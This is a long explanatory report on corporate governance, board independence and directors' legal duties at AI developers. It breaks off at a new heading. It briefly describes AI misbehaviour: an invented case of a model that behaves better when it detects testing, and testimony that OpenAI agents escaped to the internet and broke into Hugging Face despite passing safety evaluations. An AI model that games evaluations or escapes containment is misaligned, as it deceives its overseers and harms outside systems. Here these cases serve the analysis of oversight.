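# Corporate structure and board independence at AI developers

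## What the employees said was missing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems each have a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Some of these companies have changed the usual rules about who chooses the directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Both arrangements are meant to give people with no financial stake in the outcome real power over it when commercial pressure conflicts with safety.

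On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote that such arrangements were not enough. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), commonly called the Right to Warn letter, asked the companies to let their staff speak about risk without punishment.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven gave their names. Five still worked at the two companies. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Its conclusions cover the whole industry, but most of the first-hand experience behind it came from OpenAI.

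### The argument of the letter

The signatories listed risks that AI companies themselves acknowledge, from worsening inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems and human extinction. They thought that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks. But they wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this."

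The signatories also argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it. While no government oversees the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which might be the very party failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it concentrates on illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

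The premise about incentives is open to objection, because a company that causes a disaster loses customers and invites regulation, so it also has commercial reasons to be careful. This objection is strongest for harms that would affect the company soon and visibly. It is weaker for a small chance of enormous harm to everybody, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

The sentence about governance is the least supported in the letter. The signatories named no structure and described no board that had failed, though most readers in June 2024 probably remembered that OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November and reinstated him within days. Their claim was also limited, since a structure can be "not sufficient" and still be useful. No single decision by an unusual board, good or bad, would prove or refute it. That would take a run of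 cases in which such structures came under pressure.

Their four requests say something about how they viewed boards:

- Companies should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and should not punish critics by interfering with economic benefits they have already earned.
- Companies should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
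- Companies should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who make confidential risk information public after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, but asked that staff remain free to go public until then. They did not ask for different directors or a different way of electing them. Three of the four requests involve the board, each time as one recipient of concerns alongside regulators and an independent body. The signatories seem to have thought that directors should hear staff concerns but should not be relied on alone.

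The request about economic benefits followed news about OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many this was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had left without signing and expected to forfeit his. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. Even when such an agreement is never enforced, it can deter people from criticising the company if they believe they might lose their equity.

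The same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI responded by forming a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). VentureBeat reported when the letter appeared that OpenAI had announced the committee a week earlier, together with the news that it had begun training its next frontier model, and that the committee included many of the sitting directors. Altman, the chief executive, was among the first members of the committee, which was to review the safety of his own company's decisions.

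### How a company is controlled

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year and with one vote per share. The directors appoint the chief executive, who hires the senior managers, and they hire everybody else. Orders pass down this chain, and information has to pass up it.

Accountability is weaker in the upward direction, from managers to the board. Most directors have other jobs. They meet a handful of times a year and act by majority vote, and between meetings they know mainly what the managers send them. So the people the board is supposed to judge also prepare most of the evidence.

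The usual remedy includes appointing independent directors, who have no job at the company, no large financial stake in it and no other tie that would bias their judgment of its managers. Stock exchanges define "independent" more narrowly. However, a director who has never worked at the company and has no friends there depends on managers for information even more than an insider does, and can be impartial about a model without knowing anything about it.

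Nonprofit control changes who has final authority over a company. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, and they must serve the organisation's charitable purpose. If a nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of a business, its investors can be entitled to most of the profits without being able to choose who runs the business.

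A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in its founding document. Anthropic (2026), in *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described this as balancing commercial success with social and public good. Shareholders still elect a PBC's directors unless there is a further arrangement. This is why OpenAI's PBC sits beneath a nonprofit and Anthropic's has the trust.

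An invented case illustrates what this means for a safety concern. Two weeks before a new model's release, an engineer testing it notices that it behaves well when it can tell it is being tested, and worse when it cannot. She tells her team leader, who agrees that this looks bad and tells the head of safety. The head of safety raises it with the chief executive, along with six other problems. The chief executive has promised the model to customers by the end of the month, and judges that the engineers can fix the fault after release. The board next meets ten days after the release, and its paper for that meeting includes the line "some inconsistencies in evaluation, mitigation under way".

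Nobody in this story lied or meant to hide anything. The engineer, her team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive each had to decide whether to pass the concern on in full. If each of them does so four times out of five, the chance that the whole concern reaches the directors is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the engineer can write to the board directly, only her own decision matters and the chance is 80%. These numbers are made up, and real decisions are not independent, since a company where one manager softens bad news probably has others who do the same. Filtering is also useful up to a point, because a board that received every engineer's worry would be unable to find the serious ones. Still, this example shows why the signatories wanted a channel that skips the managers. They also wanted it to be anonymous because the concern can only reach the board if the engineer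 is willing to speak.

A Google employee raised a real concern by a similar route. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, had tried to change a contract between Google and the Pentagon that in his words had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his later testimony about the attempt to the New York City Council. Turner sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. According to Turner, they never finished evaluating the proposal, and Google signed the contract in the meantime. This is one side's account, and the executives may have had good reasons to take their time. But on that account no one rejected the proposal, and Google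 signed while it was still with executives who rank below the directors of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company.

### Five questions for each case

The letter and the chain of control together suggest five things to ask whenever a governance structure meets pressure.

1. Does the board learn of the concern? This depends on whether staff can reach directors without going through managers, and on whether directors go looking.
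2. Can it act? A board may know everything and have no usable tool. Dismissing the chief executive is the classic power and a very blunt one. The power to delay a release, or to order an outside review, may be worth more in practice.
3. Is it independent of those it judges? Salaries and shares matter here, and so do friendships, shared investments and the question of who can remove a director who makes trouble.
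4. Can the people it restrains change the structure? A veto is worth little if the managers or investors it annoys can vote it away.
5. Can anyone outside enforce it? If the directors ignore their own rules, someone else, such as a court, an attorney general or a shareholder, needs both the right to object and a reason to.

A structure can do well on four of these and still fail. For example, an impartial board with a firm veto can't act on a problem it never hears about. Outside enforcement is something of an exception, since it matters only after the board has allowed or committed a breach. The letter's requests are mostly about whether the board learns of a concern, and its signatories' pessimism about oversight is mostly about outside enforcement. They wrote almost nothing about the three questions in between, which special corporate structures are meant to answer.

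Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, its trust had a majority of board seats on paper, but the directors it elected could have lost a vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out who had elected each director. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, holders of common stock two and outside investors one. In early October 2026 one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The chief executive's vote decided ties, so Dario Amodei would have won a vote that split along those lines. Such a split may never have happened, since directors need not vote with whoever elected them.

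### The complaint in late 2026

More than two years after the letter, employees were still making its central complaint, and more of them were making it in public. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The page also carried a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", 27-year-old Jacob Coxon. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had resigned in September with a post on X saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

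*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) uses the word "whistleblower" loosely. It normally means someone who exposes wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would in future cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had been at Anthropic for four months, which is not long to learn how a company governs itself. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which is some evidence of his sincerity, although he kept his equity in OpenAI.

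Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's public criticism on X. He said Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. It is hard to imagine an OpenAI employee writing this under their own name in the spring of 2024. Hubinger, at least, seems to have had the freedom to criticize openly that the letter's signatories asked for. By contrast, three researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote that their removal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI answered that the three had broken rules on sensitive information.

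Coxon testified before all 51 members of the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. He came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Turner appeared remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*). Coxon said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He blamed a startup habit of moving fast and fixing things later. AI now writes most of the code at these companies, he said, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore."

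Coxon looked for oversight from outside the companies. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press story, paraphrased him as saying that without transparency and safeguards things were more likely to spiral out of control. When he resigned, he had argued that private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to develop this kind of technology. According to Coxon, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This differs from a complaint about weak boards, since a board that is independent of its managers can still face the same competitor. Days after his resignation, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needed to slow down, which suggests that ignorance among company leaders was not the main problem.

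Kokotajlo's testimony undermines the 2024 letter's assumption that the companies knew about their risks and might not disclose them. He told the council that the companies' ability to notice that a model has the wrong goals is poor and getting worse. His example was an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had reasonable-looking scores on their safety evaluations, he said, and "it took days for OpenAI to find out." If he is right, a direct line from engineers to directors solves less than it appears to. The engineer in the invented case above had noticed a problem, but a board cannot hear about a fault that no one at the company has detected. Coxon's remark about unchecked code supports the same conclusion.

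Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified. When asked to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20% because none was acceptable. She said OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that it could keep them under human control. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's standard is quite strict, but it leaves open who decides whether the case for a given model is strong enough, and whether that person's bonus or shares depend on the decision.

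SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it. Companies faced even less compulsion at the federal level, where President Trump had signed an agreement in late September that set out voluntary steps and, according to the Associated Press, largely let the companies police themselves. The letter's condition, "so long as there is no effective government oversight", still roughly held, though several states had begun to set reporting rules.

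*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November (Mills, 2026), provided the widest evidence of unease among staff. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

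The sources are anonymous and the report gives no number for "many", so it cannot show how common these views were. Talking to a journalist also doesn't prove that someone first went to the board without success. But the sources had knowledge of the models, and the decision-makers who worried them were the executives, whom a board exists to supervise.

Neither company called the worry baseless. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both replies describe decisions that management made and could presumably reverse.

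Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, but much of the formal oversight of AI is tied to release. OpenAI's SSC, for instance, can stop a release. If a company trains a model, uses it for its own research and never releases it, the directors need another occasion to ask about it and a power other than blocking release.

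## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's for-profit business, are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are also incorporated there, according to Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank. Disputes over these duties go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialised court where judges decide cases without a jury.

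Directors owe the corporation a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and not for themselves.

### The business judgment rule and the duty of oversight

When a shareholder challenges a board decision, Delaware judges begin with the business judgment rule, under which they presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. The shareholder can rebut this by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the challenge fails, even if the decision badly harmed the company.

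The rule protects a board's decision to release an AI system as well as a decision to delay it for safety. If a board with no conflict of interest listens to its safety team, debates for an afternoon and approves a release, a judge will not ask whether the release was wise. A judge will give the same deference to a board that delays the release by six months and loses customers.

The rule does not protect directors who never considered the matter. Delaware also imposes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. It is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. According to the Court of Chancery, directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or by setting one up and then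 consciously ignoring its warnings. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court classed the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. This affects whether directors have to pay damages, because most Delaware charters excuse them from damages for breaches of the duty of care, but no charter can excuse disloyalty. As Meson points out, a director who consciously disregards the need for oversight cannot rely on such a clause.

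Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty more demanding. A listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people. The company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could not leave managers to decide what to report about a risk this central to the business. It let the suit proceed without proof that the directors had received a specific warning. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it and failed to act after the first crash.

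The courts refused to dismiss both suits, which then settled without a finding that the directors were liable. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, and none of it went to the families of the dead, because a derivative suit belongs to the company.

Most oversight suits end much sooner. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first ask the board to sue, or plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. At this stage the shareholder cannot yet question witnesses or demand emails, and relies mainly on the minutes and board papers that the company must hand over on request. A company whose directors discuss risk every quarter, however superficially, can usually produce minutes that show some effort, which makes bad faith hard to infer.

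### How the duty would apply to a frontier model

Meson asks whether the AI tools a company adopts bear on a risk at the core of its business. That question is easier to answer for a company that builds frontier models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that warning, its board could hardly claim that safety had been a side issue.

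It is less certain that a judge would treat the risk like that of contaminated food. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, and Delaware judges find bad faith most readily when directors have ignored a legal obligation. When Citigroup's shareholders sued over losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery dismissed their oversight claim in 2009 because misjudging a business risk is not bad faith. A court might dismiss a claim against an AI developer's directors for the same reason if a model did harm without breaking any law. The states' new reporting rules for AI developers may therefore matter more than their modest requirements suggest, since a board that ignored them would be ignoring the law.

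In the invented case, the engineer's finding reached the board as "some inconsistencies in evaluation, mitigation under way". If her company had no safety committee and no regular safety reports, the facts would resemble Blue Bell's, and a suit after a serious accident would have a fair chance of surviving. If a safety committee met every quarter, the suit would probably fail, because the committee would count as a reporting system and one vague line would not prove that the directors knew of a danger and chose to ignore it. Managers who soften bad news before it reaches the board therefore keep the directors uninformed and also protect them in court.

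Managers are more exposed to liability. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas of responsibility. That duty would probably cover a head of safety or a chief executive who received the full warning and did nothing about it.

Directors are also in a weaker legal position once they have heard about an actual incident. If a board learned of something like the Hugging Face break-in that Kokotajlo described, changed nothing and then faced a worse incident, the directors would be in much the same position as Boeing's board after the first crash.

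Even then, the suit comes after the harm, and damages are based on what the company lost. Harm to everyone else may cost the company little, and harm on the scale Anthropic has warned of might leave no functioning court to hear the case. The duty probably helps most before any harm occurs, when company lawyers advise boards to schedule safety reports and keep minutes. Meson describes the standard as procedural, meaning that directors need not understand how a model generates an output but must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on it.

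### The public benefit corporation statute

The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of Delaware's General Corporation Law (sections 361 to 368) governs PBCs, including Anthropic and OpenAI Group. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware corporate law, presumably including the duty of oversight, applies wherever the subchapter has no rule of its own.

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Anthropic's, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance this benefit against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but does not specify how much weight each should get. A board could therefore claim to have balanced them whether it usually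 puts safety first or rarely does.

Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, they owe no duty to a person merely because the company affects that person or because its public benefit would help them, so outsiders cannot bring claims. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but a person who owns no shares cannot sue on that ground.

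Section 365(c) protects directors further. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars of stock can therefore count as disinterested when voting on a release. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, that is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise. Before Delaware amended the statute in 2020, companies had to write this last protection into their charters.

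Together with Stone v. Ritter, this has the odd result that a PBC director risks personal liability for disloyalty by never asking about safety, but risks very little by asking, hearing that the danger is grave and voting for the release anyway. That protection applies so long as the release is legal and a sensible person might have approved it.

Delaware authorised public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but no judge explained their directors' duties in a written decision until 29 July 2026, in Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management. MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans, ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debts. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted financing from two existing lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. Under the Revlon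 doctrine, from a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and judges examine how they did so more closely. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price above everything else, and dismissed the suit.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, read the ruling as confirming that section 365(b) works like a statutory business judgment rule. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect "significant protection and flexibility" for boards that are informed and disinterested. They are probably right, though they work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm named on Anthropic's registration statement. But the plaintiffs made the case easy by conceding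 that the committee was independent and attacking only its market check. They did not challenge how it had weighed the other interests, so the case did not test a claim that directors had given the public benefit too little weight.

Section 366 of the statute requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and judges whether the company has met them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or seek outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

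A PBC can also give up that status. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form, section 363 required the votes of two-thirds of the shares to leave it. The section's heading still included the words "votes required" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). The 2020 amendments removed the special vote, and section 363 now covers only nonprofits, which may not merge with a PBC. Leaving the form now follows the general rule for changing a charter: the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general votes, so outside shareholders could not force the change alone. Musk's xAI, which had been a PBC under Nevada law, dropped that status by May 2024.

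### Who can sue over the balance

Under section 367, plaintiffs who want to enforce the balancing duty must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough at any company worth more than $100 million. The version in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, but the current one covers every kind of action, so plaintiffs cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own names.

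Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO shares at $83 on 18 November, so plaintiffs need 24,097 shares to reach $2,000,000 at that price. For the 2% test, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) counts 13,086,672,593 outstanding shares, based on the company's filing of 10 November. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had sold 155 million more shares than planned in that filing and that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million. That brings the total to about 13.39 billion.

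| Basis | Shares needed | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million of stock (listed company) | 24,097 | $2.0 million |
| 2% of outstanding shares | about 268 million | about $22.2 billion |
| 2% of fully diluted shares | about 359 million | about $29.8 billion |

The diluted figure appears here because press valuations often use it. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gave a diluted value of $1.49 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, including options and awards that have not yet become stock. Section 367 refers to outstanding shares, so $22 billion is the better estimate.

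Listing therefore cut the cost of the minimum stake by a factor of about 11,000, and a group of 241 people with 100 shares each could now qualify. The law still requires a shareholder suing on the company's behalf to have held stock at the time of the decision in question, so people who first bought at the listing cannot bring a derivative suit over earlier board decisions. Oversight suits enforce the general duty of loyalty and not the balancing duty, so the $2 million threshold should not apply to them and a single share would be enough.

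Plaintiffs in a balancing suit could not win much. Damages are unlikely, since a standard charter clause would excuse directors who had no conflict of interest, and in a derivative suit any money would go to Anthropic. A judge might declare that the directors had failed to balance, block a decision, or send it back for them to reconsider. The directors could then look at the evidence properly and reach the same answer. If the suit survived a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might be more useful to them than the court's order.

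Plaintiffs also don't have to care about safety. A fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could buy $2 million of stock and sue, claiming that a later pause neglected shareholders' returns. MPower's shareholders complained about money, and investors with money at stake seem more likely than safety advocates to pay for this kind of litigation. Section 365(b) would also protect a cautious board against suits by these investors.

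### Charities and attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, so in the United States the job of holding its directors to its purpose falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public the charity exists to benefit and needs no stake in it. The attorney general can demand documents, ask a court to remove directors or stop the misuse of charitable assets, and object when a charity wants to restructure. Courts let few other outsiders sue. The PBC statute gives the attorney general no comparable role.

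The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it, and both set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. This supervision is much stronger than a statement to shareholders every two years. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other duties, and the public generally cannot compel the office to act. The office's lawyers also know more about charity law than about evaluating AI models. Because the supervision depends on there being a charity, it extends to OpenAI Group only through the Foundation's control and OpenAI's promises. Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no such supervisor.

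### Permission and compulsion

Defenders of the PBC form value it because it lets a board limit its pursuit of profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must aim at long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only when doing so serves that aim. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. Directors of a PBC, by contrast, "can and must balance" the three interests, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote after Drakes Landing. In a 2014 article cited by Greco and Guarnera, Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued that the business judgment rule would protect a board that balanced them in good faith. Investors also get fair warning. According to Dina, Anthropic asked buyers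 in its prospectus to try not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms".

How much the public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds is debatable. An ordinary board can nearly always defend a delayed release as protecting the company's reputation, and a judge will rarely question that reason. The PBC form matters more when the board can't make that kind of argument, because restraint would plainly cost shareholders money permanently, or because a buyer offers a high price and intends to close the safety team. After Drakes Landing, a PBC's board can refuse that buyer and openly state its reason.

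Critics reply that permission does little if directors come under pressure not to use it. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a process they called amoral drift. A bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each shareholder sells, even if they would prefer the company to stay clean, because they know their small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales suggested protecting companies with charter provisions, unequal voting rights or boards like those of charitable foundations.

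*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this and will probably drift anyway. It attributes the drift to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits. Directors can shut out shareholders, but they cannot run an AI company without researchers or computing power. Its main example is Altman's reinstatement in 2023 under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff.

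That is one case, and employees can also push the other way, as the Right to Warn signatories did. But the critics are right that the statute compels very little. A company that wants stricter duties for its directors has to write them into its charter, as OpenAI Group did by barring its directors from considering shareholders' returns in safety and security decisions.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would guarantee the kind of reporting channel that Blue Bell lacked and make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them about a problem. Directors could also use the committee's minutes as evidence in court. But unless the amendment gave the committee power to stop a release, the rest of the board could hear its advice and go ahead anyway.

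## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had more freedom than the PBC statute gives directors. No shareholder could vote them out, and their duty was to a charitable purpose, which they did not have to balance against investors' returns. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

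### The structure at the time

OpenAI started in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. Its mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and to make sure it benefits humanity. By 2019 the board had decided that donations would not pay for the research. It created a for-profit partnership that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff, with capped returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, later investors had lower caps, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

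The caps on investors' returns were generous. Microsoft invested $13 billion, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts a hundredfold return on that at $1.3 trillion. A cap at that level would have limited Microsoft's returns only if OpenAI had become one of the largest companies in the world.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how the nonprofit kept control through a small company it wholly owned. That company was the general partner of the partnership and also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49%. The nonprofit's board therefore ran the whole group, although the nonprofit's share of the partnership was no more than half. Investors and employees all signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

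Six people sat on the board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, it described most of its board as independent and said that the independent directors held no equity. That was true of the four directors who remained, but the three outsiders had made up only half of the original six-member board. Independent directors were a majority of that board only if Altman counted as one. According to Toner, he used to present himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

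### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew in advance.

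When the board dismissed Altman, many employees expected to sell some of their shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Outside investors began to withdraw from the sale, and some considered writing their existing OpenAI equity down to zero. By Saturday, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite, the directors wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and staff.

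The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He recalled a weekend call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about the proposal, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

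On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there, and OpenAI's staff sent the directors a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The staff said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*).

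About 500 people signed the letter at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

The letter had no legal effect, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining board seats and no investor or employee had the right to remove them. But late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, neither with a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury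 secretary, joined as a director.

The new board promised an independent review of what had happened. It also let Microsoft appoint a non-voting observer, a position Microsoft gave up the following year because of antitrust concerns. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

### What the directors knew

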